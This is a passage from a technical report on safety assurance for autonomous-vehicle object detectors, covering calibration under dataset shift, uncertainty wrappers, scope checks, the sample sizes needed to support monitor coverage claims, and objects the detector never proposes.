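Taylor and colleagues found the same effect in real images, though with missed objects instead of wrong boxes. They chose a single threshold using photographs of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms together, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. In fog, that threshold missed 25.1% on average and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but a vehicle would have had trouble choosing between them, because the weather estimators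 they built from camera images alone could not reliably identify fog.

### Kinds of dataset shift

In the fog example, only the mix of known conditions changes. This is a mild case of covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, but each input is as likely as before to produce a correct box.

Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the members of each class look the same, as may happen when a vehicle moves to a city with more cyclists. Under conditional shift, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, a shape that was always a litter bin in the test recordings may now be a delivery robot that is about to move.

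A vehicle can also encounter conditions that are missing from the recordings. Rueß and Burton point out that a system's operating domain can drift towards conditions nobody considered during design.

### How far accuracy can fall

Total variation distance measures how much two distributions P and Q differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

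The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Now take all boxes in one score bin, each with its outcome (correct or wrong), and let P be their distribution in testing and Q their distribution on the road. "The box is correct" is one of the events A, so its probability cannot change by more than the largest gap:

|accuracy on the road − accuracy in testing| ≤ TV(P, Q).

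In the example, the share of fog rises from 5% to 50%, so the distance is 0.45 and the bound allows accuracy to fall from 90% to 45%. Accuracy actually falls to 72%. The full drop of 0.45 would occur only if every box that disappeared had been correct and every replacement was wrong. The distance does not rule this out, so a developer who knows only the distance cannot promise more than 45%.

The distance has to be measured within the bin. If developers know only the distance between the two distributions over all boxes, they have to divide it by the bin's share of the boxes. For example, if the bin around 0.9 holds 5% of all boxes and the overall distance is 0.02, accuracy in that bin can change by up to 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4, because the whole shift may fall on those boxes.

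The distance is unknown for conditions that nobody has sampled. Samples can show that the distance is large but not that it is small. Suppose a second network is given equal numbers of boxes from the test and from the road, and correctly identifies the source of 95% of them. The distance is then at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, and the bound allows a bin with 90% accuracy in testing to contain only wrong boxes on the road. If the network can't tell the two sources apart, a better network still might. Almost any network can tell day from night, so the bound is useless for the changes that worry developers most.

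More elaborate statistical methods have the same problem. Conformal risk control, which Taylor and colleagues use to set their thresholds, guarantees an average error rate without assuming anything about the shape of the data. But it assumes that the calibration images and the images in use are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. Taylor and colleagues explain that without this assumption, the guarantee loosens in proportion to the total variation distances between the calibration images and the image in use. A later version gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the current one, but how much the remaining difference loosens the guarantee is still unknown in practice.

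### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A developer can recover a useful guarantee by making an assumption about the shift. For example, the developer can reweight the test data to match the mix of inputs on the road. If fog makes up 5% of the boxes in the test and 50% in use, each fog box gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10 and each clear box gets 0.50 ÷ 0.95 = 0.53. The weighted accuracy is 72%, which is the correct figure for use. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, gives the two conditions for reweighting to work: the outcome for a given input must stay the same, and the test data must include every kind of input that occurs in use.

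Meeting one of these conditions makes the other harder to meet. If the input is described coarsely, for example as "fog", weather records may supply the weights. But boxes in thick fog are probably wrong more often than boxes in mist, so the outcome for "fog" won't stay the same. A finer description, such as the whole image, makes the outcome much more likely to stay the same, but nobody knows how often each possible image occurs on the road.

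Developers can instead assume that only the class frequencies change. For a monitor, the classes are "correct box" and "wrong box". Suppose that 80% of correct boxes and 20% of wrong ones pass a threshold in all conditions. If 56% of all boxes pass on a new road, then 60% of the boxes there must be correct, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Developers could work this out without annotating any new images.

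The LiDAR tests in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* can be used to check this assumption. Before any threshold was applied, 33% of boxes were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain. The typical values of the confidence-based uncertainty measure hardly changed for either correct or wrong boxes. In clear weather, 12% of accepted boxes were wrong. If only the frequencies of correct and wrong boxes had changed, the odds of a wrong box would have grown by a factor of (42 ÷ 58) ÷ (33 ÷ 67) = 1.47, and about 17% of accepted boxes would have been wrong in rain, which matches what Patel and Jung measured. The agreement may be partly luck, because the rain data come from only 24 recorded scenes.

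The assumption failed in the other comparisons, which showed two differences that changed frequencies alone would not have caused. On the KITTI dataset, the measure based on how well the networks' boxes overlap separated correct from wrong boxes less well at far distance (AUROC 0.845) than at near distance (0.915). Its median for correct boxes was also lower on KITTI (0.12) than on nuScenes (0.23).

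The remaining option is to assume a limit on the size of the shift. If developers can argue that boxes from fog will never make up more than 20% of the bin, and accuracy in clear weather stays at 92%, overall accuracy can't fall below 0.8 × 92% = 73.6%, even if every box in fog is wrong. Weather records could support such a limit, although the share of boxes from fog isn't the same as the share of hours with fog. The 73.6% is an average over the whole bin and doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy for pedestrians in fog.

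How believable each assumption is depends on what changes.

| Assumption | Weather | Geography | New object types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weights correct the mix | Believable for fog as thick as in the recordings, not for thicker fog | Believable for streets like those in the recordings, doubtful for unfamiliar vehicles and road layouts | Not believable, because there are no test boxes to reweight |
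| Only class frequencies change | Roughly true for rain in one LiDAR test, unlikely for fog that changes how people look | Believable if a city has more cyclists of a familiar kind, doubtful if its vehicles look different | Not believable, because the class did not exist in the test |
| The shift stays below a limit | Believable if records show how rare the weather is | Believable for a fixed service area, not for a move to another country | Believable if the object is rare, but the average then says almost nothing about meeting one |

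### Recalibration that did not carry over

Experiments show how bad these possible failures tend to be. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They tested classifiers. Later researchers, including Patel and Jung, cite the paper as evidence that calibration degrades under shift.

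Beemelmanns and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on detectors. They trained a six-camera detector and a LiDAR detector on nuScenes, then recalibrated the scores on 40% of the validation data and tested them on the other 60%. To test them under shift, they used versions of the data with artificial snow, fog, darkness, blur and other disturbances, each at three levels of severity. Their strongest standard method for the camera detector, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the accuracy observed for similar scores and never maps a higher score to a lower accuracy. They fitted it either once for all objects or separately for each of ten classes.

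| Calibration error | Original conditions | Disturbed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, not recalibrated | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, recalibrated once for all classes | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Camera, recalibrated for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| LiDAR, not recalibrated | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| LiDAR, recalibrated for each class | 1.9% | 7.1% |

Beemelmanns and colleagues conclude that under these disturbances the standard methods do little better than no recalibration. That is fair for the camera detector with one correction for all classes, but too harsh for the class-by-class versions, which removed a good part of the error. The error figure that a developer would have put in the safety case did not hold for either detector. The camera detector's error was about two and a half times the 3.0% measured in the original conditions, and the LiDAR detector's was almost four times its original 1.9%.

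They also trained and recalibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. Isotonic regression for each class cut the error there from 10.1% to 5.1%. They give no matching figure for Boston, so the result shows that recalibration helped in Singapore, but not how much of its benefit was lost in the move from Boston.

The benefit of recalibration sometimes disappears when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on clean satellite images and applied it to satellite images with artificial cloud. For models pretrained on satellite data, the mean calibration error was 0.400 before rescaling and 0.403 after. For general-purpose models, it rose from 0.241 to 0.251. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration can make image classifiers' calibration worse under severe shifts.

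Scores can also become too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a model on clear and adverse BDD100K driving images to estimate the probability that a box is real. On other images from the same dataset, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In fog photographs from another dataset, 17% of the boxes it scored at about 9.1% were real. If a developer accepts ten false alarms to avoid one miss, their decision rule discards boxes scored below 9.1%, so in that fog the vehicle would discard boxes just under the threshold that were worth keeping. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* reports that errors occur in both directions, can vary with the class, size and position of the object, and are difficult to correct without annotated data from the new conditions. Because scores can be too low as well as too high, a developer can't simply lower them all by a safety margin.

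The effect of a shift also depends on the detector. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, which involved no recalibration, Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The error of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The three YOLO models' errors stayed between 0.012 and 0.022 in all conditions, even though their mean average precision fell by more than half at night. This may be because low-scoring boxes diluted the calibration error.

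### Uncertainty that rises under shift

A monitor doesn't need perfect calibration in fog if its uncertainty rises with the errors. Beemelmanns and colleagues looked for such a signal inside the detector, which represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. They fitted a statistical model to the lists for correctly detected objects in the training data. The model returns a density, which is high for candidates that resemble those objects and low for unfamiliar ones. As they artificially brightened the camera images, the density fell step by step. Computing it required no annotations of the brightened images.

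They then used the density to adjust the recalibrated scores. This cut the camera detector's calibration error from 8.4% to 6.5% in artificial darkness and from 5.1% to 3.6% in Singapore, but raised it from 5.9% to 6.9% in artificial fog. On the measure that also accounts for a box's position, the adjustment helped in both darkness and fog. The density is therefore a useful sign that conditions have changed, but a developer still has to test in each condition whether using it to adjust the scores improves them.

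Most of these disturbances are artificial, and real fog may affect a detector differently. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers, where researchers have tested many related methods mainly on synthetic corruptions.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a warning. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied fog density and the height of the sun, and measured how much the results of several models differed. Detection got worse as the fog thickened, and the models disagreed most in dense fog with a low sun, which is close to the conditions around the pedestrian on the unlit road. They also disagreed strongly in one test with no fog, rain or cloud, where a partly hidden object was detected late enough to make driving at 30 mph potentially unsafe. A monitor that only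 recognised bad weather would have given no warning in that test.

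## Evidence of calibration an assessor could accept

A pooled calibration result can hide a failure in fog, so an assessor will want evidence that tests the safety case's claim more directly. Suppose a developer claims that a monitor flags at least 90% of dangerous misses. Calibration results for each condition in the ODD support this claim only weakly. Results from places or conditions not used in development are stronger, and a direct count of the errors the monitor catches is stronger still. A runtime check that the vehicle remains within the tested conditions lets the assessor apply that count to driving on the road. Field data are the strongest evidence, because they come from the roads the claim is about and can prove it wrong.

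### Calibration for each condition

In the invented example of boxes scored 0.9, 260 of the 500 boxes from fog were correct. That is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 56%. Chance can't explain such a large gap from 90%, so the developer can't treat these scores as probabilities in fog. Where the interval includes the score, the developer has some support for using the score in calculations.

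Narrow intervals require a lot of data. If about 90% of the boxes in a bin are correct, a developer needs about 140 independent boxes to measure that share to within five percentage points, and about 860 to measure it to within two. With ten score bins in each of 20 conditions, the developer would need about 28,000 boxes even to measure each share to within five points.

An assessor can first criticize this evidence for leaving out missed objects, which have no score and appear in none of the intervals. The conditions may also be too coarse, for example if they count mist and thick fog together. The intervals are too narrow if many of the boxes show the same few people.

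### Why successive frames are not independent

A pedestrian who is in view for two seconds appears in 20 frames at ten frames per second. The clothing, the fog and the background barely change, so a detector that gets one frame wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. A standard correction for this is

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per encounter and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same encounter. If the 500 fog boxes show 25 pedestrians in 20 frames each and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 48 independent cases. The interval around 52% then widens to about 38% to 66%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 25.

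Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, using a network that classifies traffic signs. The network was wrong on 7.89% of images. For series of ten images of the same sign, they took the class that the network chose most often. That vote can fail only if at least five of the ten images are wrong. If the errors were independent, this would happen in fewer than 0.1% of series, but the vote failed in 3.69%. They also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive images, which is correct only for independent errors, and got highly overconfident estimates.

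The natural unit is therefore the encounter, meaning one pedestrian on one occasion, whom the monitor either flags in time or doesn't. Encounters can still depend on each other if they all come from one foggy evening on one street, so an assessor should ask how many different trips the recordings cover.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs and others at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, developed a more systematic form of calibration by condition, called an uncertainty wrapper. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and estimates its error rate from the circumstances of each image. In the traffic-sign study, Groß and colleagues built one as follows.

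1. They defined the failure, a wrong sign class, and the intended scope, a passenger car driving in Germany.
2. They described each image by quality factors, such as rain, darkness, haze, backlight, motion blur and dirt on the lens.
3. They trained a decision tree, which asks up to eight questions in a row about these factors and so divides the images into parts with similar error rates.
4. They ran separate calibration images through the tree, merged parts until each held at least 200 samples, and calculated an upper bound on the error rate in each part at 99.9% confidence.
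5. In use, the wrapper finds the part to which a new image belongs and reports that part's bound as the uncertainty.

A full wrapper also has a scope model, which estimates the probability that the network is operating outside its intended scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* gives the example of comparing the vehicle's GPS position with the boundaries of the intended area. The wrapper combines the scope model's estimate with the bound from the tree.

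The bound depends on the number of samples as well as the errors. If a part has 200 independent samples and no errors, the bound is

1 − 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 3.4%.

With 1,000 samples and no errors, the uncertainty falls to 0.7%. Rare conditions therefore get a high uncertainty simply because the developers have little data on them, which is appropriate for a safety case.

Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to series of images and added factors such as the number of earlier images that agreed with the current vote. The extended wrapper estimated an uncertainty of 0.72% for 65.9% of cases, and its estimates were not measurably overconfident on the test set. An assessor can also read the tree to see which conditions the developers grouped together, which is much harder with a network's own scores.

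The 0.72% bound is probably too low if the calculation treated the calibration images as independent cases, as it appears to. The researchers produced these images by rendering each of 392 recorded series in 28 artificial weather and lighting settings. If each series counted as only one case, the bound would be 1.7% even with no errors. The settings do add variety, so the images are worth more as evidence than 392 independent cases, but less than if every image were independent.

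The study also used cropped images of signs and left out the scope model, so it doesn't show how a wrapper would perform with a detector that has to find pedestrians. A developer could define the failure as "misses a pedestrian in this frame" and calibrate a wrapper for that, because the quality factors are available even when the detector outputs no box. But the bound would be an average for the part and would not show which pedestrian the detector had missed. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses another weakness, which is that a slight increase in rain can move an image into a different part and change its uncertainty abruptly.

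### Places, conditions and sensors held out of development

If developers divide their recordings at random, images from the same street end up in both the training set and the test set. Developers get a better test by setting aside all recordings from one city, season or type of camera before training. Good results on those recordings support the claim that the monitor can cope with that kind of change.

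Each place now counts as one independent case. Suppose a developer picks five cities at random from those in the ODD, and the monitor meets its target in all five. The developer can then claim with 95% confidence only that the monitor would meet its target in at least 55% of the cities, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. To raise that figure to 95%, the monitor would have to meet its target in all of 59 randomly chosen cities. The transfer from Boston to Singapore that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested counts as a single case.

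Held-out data also lose their value if developers look at the results, adjust the threshold and test again. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (2026) describes a method that ranks a power grid's constraints by importance, then uses calibration data to decide how many to enforce. The aim is to overlook a constraint in at most 5% of cases, but the rate was 16.4% when the ranking came from the same data as the calibration. An assessor should therefore ask for a record of every use of the held-out recordings, and check that developers did not build a wrapper's tree from its calibration images.

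### How many errors a developer has to collect

A count of caught errors is direct evidence of diagnostic coverage, provided that the developer has first named the dangerous errors and said how early an alarm must come. The developer then collects n independent errors and finds that the monitor missed k of them. The count supports a coverage of at least c with 95% confidence if

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) (1 − c)ⁱ cⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05.

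The left side is the chance of so few uncaught errors if the true coverage were exactly c. The last column is based on an assumed rate of one dangerous detector error per 1,000 encounters.

| Uncaught errors | Errors needed for 90% coverage | Errors needed for 99% coverage | Encounters needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | about 299,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | about 473,000 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | about 628,000 |

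If a vehicle meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 kilometres, collecting 299,000 encounters would take 299 million kilometres of driving. Errors are easier to collect for a bad detector, so one that errs in 1% of encounters needs only a tenth of the distance. Developers can avoid some of this driving by staging encounters with dummies on a test track, but they then have to justify the mix of clothing, positions and weather they chose.

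The developer also has to fix the sample size in advance. Otherwise, a developer who tests 299 errors and finds one uncaught could continue to 473 in the hope of finding no more. If true coverage is exactly 99%, allowing this second attempt raises the overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Making a separate claim for every combination of conditions is impractical. In Hawkins's stop-sign example for BSI, the levels of weather, light and damage form a grid of up to 1,728 combinations. At 299 errors per combination, the developer would need about 517,000 errors for the full grid, which means about 517 million encounters if one in 1,000 produces an error. If the monitor's coverage were just below 99% in every combination, about 86 combinations would still pass by chance. To be 95% confident that all the claims hold at once, the developer would need about 1,040 errors per combination, all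 of them caught.

Developers therefore have to group combinations, as the tree in an uncertainty wrapper does. An assessor can challenge the grouping by looking for a bad combination inside a good group. For example, a group with ten uncaught errors out of 1,000 can look safe even when all ten involved a wet road and low sun.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how much a small sample can reduce the coverage claimed for a monitor. In their example, a detector may miss a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of images. It fails on about 200 of 100,000 test images, and a monitor catches 85 of these failures. The monitor's observed coverage is 42.5%, but only about 30% can be claimed at the 99.99% confidence they require. At 95% confidence, the figure would be about 37%.

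Wrong annotations reduce the credit further. Without a monitor, the detector in this example has to miss fewer than 149 of the 100,000 signs. If 0.1% of the annotations are wrong, and each wrong one might hide a miss, the limit drops to 64. The same problem affects pedestrians in fog, since the annotator may also miss a person the detector misses. An assessor could ask a second team to annotate a sample of the images independently, or ask for reference data from another sensor.

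### What synthetic data can add

Synthetic images are useful where real errors are scarce. A developer can render the same pedestrian at ten fog densities and find the density at which the detector fails and whether the monitor raises an alarm first. The software that generates the scene also supplies the pedestrian's position. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* points out that synthetic data can therefore reduce the risk of labelling errors, but that they add the risk that the images or their mix don't match the real environment.

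Synthetic data can't show how often an error happens on the road, because the developer chose how often each scene appears. They are also unlikely to reveal triggering conditions that nobody thought to simulate. Images of one pedestrian rendered in 28 kinds of weather don't count as 28 independent cases, because they all show the same pedestrian.

A reasonable way to test the synthetic images is to recreate some real encounters and compare the detector's results. If the detector misses 12 of 40 pedestrians on real foggy roads but only 2 of the same 40 in the synthetic versions, the synthetic fog is too easy. Agreement in light fog supports using the images for light fog. It is weaker support for using them for thick fog, where there may be no real recordings for comparison.

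### Checking that the vehicle is within the tested scope

Even a well-measured coverage figure applies only to conditions like those in the test. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst about everything else: outside the tested scope, every output may be a dangerous failure. Apart from a negligible term, their bound on the probability of an unflagged failure is

m(1 − o)(1 − c) + o(1 − s),

where m is the upper bound on the detector's failure rate within the scope, c the lower bound on the monitor's coverage, o the probability of being outside the scope, and s the share of such cases that a scope check catches.

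In the stop-sign example, the whole expression must not exceed 0.2%. If the vehicle is outside the scope 0.05% of the time, that leaves 0.15% for failures within it. A monitor with 30% coverage raises the permitted failure rate m to 0.21%. Half of the out-of-scope cases come from driving outside Germany, and a GPS check catches 99% of those, which raises m to 0.25%. The safety case can therefore give both the monitor and the scope check definite but modest credit.

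The GPS check is easy to quantify because a map shows Germany's borders. Kläs and colleagues recommend using more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but consider it questionable to include them in a numerical argument because nobody has a representative sample of all the unfamiliar things a vehicle might meet. An assessor should accept such a detector as an extra safeguard, but set s to zero for it in the formula unless the developer can name the cases it covers and show how often it catches them.

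Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) explains how SafeML, one of these advanced methods, works. At design time, developers store the distribution of selected features of the training data. In operation, SafeML collects a batch of inputs, computes the distribution of the same features, and measures its distance from the stored distribution. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the vehicle can disregard the network's output or change its behaviour.

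One of the distance measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions F and G:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

For example, if 30% of the training images but 80% of the latest batch have a brightness below 0.2, the distance for brightness is at least 0.5.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, fitted a curve that converts distance into an expected error rate, because a large distance alone doesn't show how many outputs are wrong. They fitted it using batches of 50 traffic-sign images with different shares of wrong outputs. They calibrated the curve on images with artificial fog and frost, then tested it on blurred images, counting a batch as bad if more than half of its outputs were wrong. Depending on the distance measure, the method missed at most one bad batch, but between 38% and 74% of the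 batches it rejected were acceptable.

When the researchers lowered the limit to 40% wrong answers and returned to fog and frost, the new method missed 15 to 29 bad batches. SafeML's original thresholds missed about 100 with three of the four distance measures. With the fourth, they missed none but rejected 353 acceptable batches. The new method is clearly better, but the test with blurred images contained only about eight bad batches. Catching eight out of eight supports a coverage of only 69% with 95% confidence. This figure also assumes that the batches are independent, but the researchers formed them with a sliding window.

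Farhad and colleagues note that the method needs adapting for object recognition, where an image has no single right answer. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* applies it to a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The estimated uncertainty was 0.01 to 0.15 for ten batches from COCO and 0.43 to 0.47 for ten from Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. The higher estimates show that the Cityscapes images were unfamiliar, but they don't show that the detector failed on them, because the comparison doesn't include its error rate on Cityscapes.

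This kind of check is also slow. At ten frames per second, collecting a batch of 50 images takes five seconds, much longer than the 1.4 seconds available in the stopped-car scenario. It suits fog that thickens over several minutes, but it can't warn of a single pedestrian whom the detector has missed on an otherwise familiar road.

### Field data that can overturn the claim

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year covers 50 million kilometres annually. At the rates assumed above, it would take about six years to produce the 299 errors needed to support a claim of 99% coverage. Evidence against a false claim can appear much sooner. If the monitor misses two of the first 30 errors, which the fleet would produce in about seven months, the developer has good reason to doubt the claim, since this would happen less than 4% of the time if coverage were really 99%.

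The developer should state before release how many uncaught errors would overturn the claim, for instance through a safety performance indicator. An assessor can then ask how the fleet finds errors that raised no alarm and whether the detector has changed since the tests. The assessor can also ask whether the vehicles drove in the difficult conditions at all, because driving in sunshine, however far, adds almost nothing to a claim about fog.

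*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* treats field data as a reason to reopen the whole safety argument. Observations that confirm the argument's assumptions may justify looser restrictions, but only after the developers have repeated the assurance work. If the developers discover a new triggering condition or a false assumption, they may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until they have a new argument.

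### Recording doubt in the safety case

A confidence interval expresses only the doubt that comes from a limited sample. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd) proposes that developers also record other doubts wherever the safety argument relies on context, evidence or inference. It grades the doubts on four levels taken from the economist Dow. Level 1 is randomness in the world itself, and level 2 is the uncertainty of a probability estimate, which a confidence interval can express. Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and valid. At level 4, people don't know enough about how the system and its environment work to trust any number.

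The uncertainty at each level may be mild, severe or so great that no judgement is possible. By their definition, an argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four.

The record for the pedestrian monitor might look like this. The entries are invented, but several of the responses come from Burton and Herd's pedestrian recognition example.

| Doubt | Where it enters | Level | Response |
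|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor may have done well in the test by luck | Evidence | 2 | Claim the lower confidence bound, not the measured share |
| The recorded fog may be thinner than fog on the road | Evidence | 3 | Compare it with weather records, and test on held-out places |
| The list of dangerous errors may be incomplete | Inference | 3 | Repeat the safety analysis after each round of tests |
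| Developers may not have foreseen everything a pedestrian can look like | Context | 4 | Detect all obstacles, human or not, and restrict the ODD |

Burton and Herd found checks for unfamiliar inputs especially hard to support. Developers have to define "unfamiliar" precisely, collect enough rare cases, and show that unfamiliarity causes the errors. Their suggested remedies include dedicated tests with synthetic data and experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong outputs.

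They also warn that methods for combining all the doubts into one number depend on subjective confidence values. Separate entries are better because an assessor can challenge "the fog may be too thin" more easily than an overall confidence of 0.83.

### Standards on uncertainty quantification

The most specific published document is DIN SPEC 92005, available free from the German standards body (DIN, 2024). According to its contents list, clause 7 gives requirements and recommendations on topics including statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, situational awareness, and integration into the larger system. Annex B gives examples of calibration metrics and methods. No maximum calibration error or minimum coverage appears in the titles, so developers will probably have to justify those figures themselves.

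Annex C applies an uncertainty wrapper to traffic signs. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* discloses that Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the document, so the annex is useful guidance but not an independent endorsement.

ISO/IEC is developing *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, with the planned number TS 25223. It became a registered project on 6 August 2024, and DIN names the joint working group on functional safety and AI systems as the responsible committee. The proposal, which BSI opened for comment, explains that existing AI standards don't cover the subject in detail and calls for "objectively verifiable criteria". Its planned clauses closely follow the structure of DIN SPEC 92005.

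For now, a developer can use the DIN document as a checklist but has no agreed pass mark to meet. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems*, a page advertising the institute's services, likewise says that compliance is often unclear and that there is no common approach to handling uncertainty.

### A specimen claim

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) recommends that a statistical guarantee keep two figures apart: the confidence that comes from the data collection, and the acceptable risk in operation. With invented results, a claim about the pedestrian monitor could read:

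> This claim covers unlit roads in the service area, at speeds up to 50 km/h and with visibility between 50 and 200 metres. If the detector has reported no box for a pedestrian in the vehicle's path by the time the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the monitor raises an alarm before the distance falls to 30 metres in at least 90% of such encounters, whether or not the detector formed a candidate box. The monitor raises at most five false alarms per 1,000 km. Each figure holds with 95% confidence for conditions like those in the test, where the monitor flagged 59 of 61 independent misses in time and raised 30 false alarms over 10,000 km. The claim applies to the tested versions of the detector, monitor and camera. It lapses if any of them changes, or if 11 or more of 60 misses sampled in service had no timely alarm.

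The 90% refers to encounters on the road. The 95% means that if the developers repeated the whole data collection many times, a bound calculated in this way would be correct at least 95% of the time. Both figures hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence.

The measured share was 59 out of 61, or 97%, but a sample of this size supports a claim of only 90%. The phrase "conditions like those in the test" is not quantified, so the developer has to support it with the held-out places, the scope check and the record of doubts. The claim also does not cover calibration, so if planning software used the scores as probabilities, the developer would need a second claim with calibration results for each condition.

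## Objects the detector never proposes

If a safety case claims that a monitor flags 90% of missed pedestrians, that percentage has to be calculated over all of them, including people for whom the detector never formed a candidate box. A monitor that uses confidence scores relies on the premise that every dangerous error comes with high uncertainty, but the detector may produce no score for an object it misses.

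### Calibration covers only reported boxes

Calibration describes only the boxes that a detector reports, so it doesn't measure how many objects the detector misses. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrian boxes on a set of test images, all with a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated whether the images show 1,000 pedestrians, of whom it missed 100, or 1,300, of whom it missed 400.

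Testers have no obvious way to fix this by also scoring the empty parts of the image. Lane asks how many non-objects there are in an empty image, and there is no answer. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) gives this as the reason for using precision, which needs only the reported boxes, instead of accuracy, which also needs a count of correct rejections.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, distinguish two properties. A detector is locally calibrated if the scores of its reported boxes match how often they are correct. It is globally calibrated if the match also holds everywhere else in the image, where the lack of a box counts as a score of 0. One of their measures of global calibration is

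sum over correct boxes of (1 − score)² + sum over false boxes of score² + number of missed objects.

In the example, the correct boxes contribute 900 × 0.01 = 9 and the false ones 100 × 0.81 = 81. The total is 190 with 1,000 pedestrians and 490 with 1,300.

Conde and colleagues added more and more missed objects to the results of a YOLOv5 detector. The usual calibration error did not change, while all three of their own measures got worse. When they blurred the test images and added noise, the usual error rose a little and then fell as the disturbance became stronger, while their own measures kept rising. Recalibrating the scores lowered the usual error on undisturbed images but improved none of the measures that count missed objects.

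Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) show in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* that a developer who picks the score threshold with the lowest calibration error will tend to discard nearly all boxes, and so miss more objects, because the usual calibration error doesn't penalize misses. Their alternative averages the error over real objects and assigns an error of 1 to any object that no box overlaps sufficiently.

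These corrected measures belong in a safety case, but they need annotated images, so a monitor can't compute them on the road. There, the vehicle would need the probability that the space ahead is free. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that ordinary detectors don't provide one. In training, a detector learns to treat everything outside the annotated boxes as background, but the training objective doesn't include estimating how likely a region without boxes is to be empty. They propose a different kind of detector that estimates this probability.

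### Where a detector can lose an object

An object can drop out at several points between the camera image and the final list of boxes. The examples in this table are invented.

| How the detector loses the pedestrian | Example | Number left for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box | The first stage ranks every box on the pedestrian below its cut-off | At most a low objectness score, and no class score |
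| Badly placed candidate | The only box covers the legs, with an IoU of 0.3 | A score, possibly high, for a box in the wrong place |
| Wrong class | "Bicycle" scores 0.80 | A high score for the wrong class |
| Verdict of background | "Person" scores 0.02 and "background" 0.97 | A score near zero, as on empty road |
| Score under the threshold | "Person" scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.4 | The 0.35, until the detector deletes the box |
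| Removal as a duplicate | A person half-hidden behind another scores 0.8, and the one in front 0.9 | The 0.8, until the detector deletes the box |

Whether a monitor can flag a missed person depends largely on where developers connect it. If it reads only the final list of detections, it may have no entry to assess for the missed person in the last three rows. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) works from the final list, estimating an error probability for each box that remains after duplicate removal. That probability doesn't cover missed objects, which the paper evaluates separately, for instance by recall.

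A monitor that reads the candidates before deletion has access to the 0.35 and the 0.8. These cases are the most promising because the detector found the person and then discarded the evidence. When the detector classifies a person as background, the monitor can still read the score of 0.02, but that score is much harder to use because the detector gives similar scores to countless patches of road, hedge and sky.

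When the detector misplaces a box or assigns the wrong class, the planner still receives an object, which may be enough to make the vehicle brake. But the monitor doesn't flag the error if the confidence score is high, for example when the detector reports a pedestrian as a bicycle with a score of 0.80.

### How often each kind of loss happens

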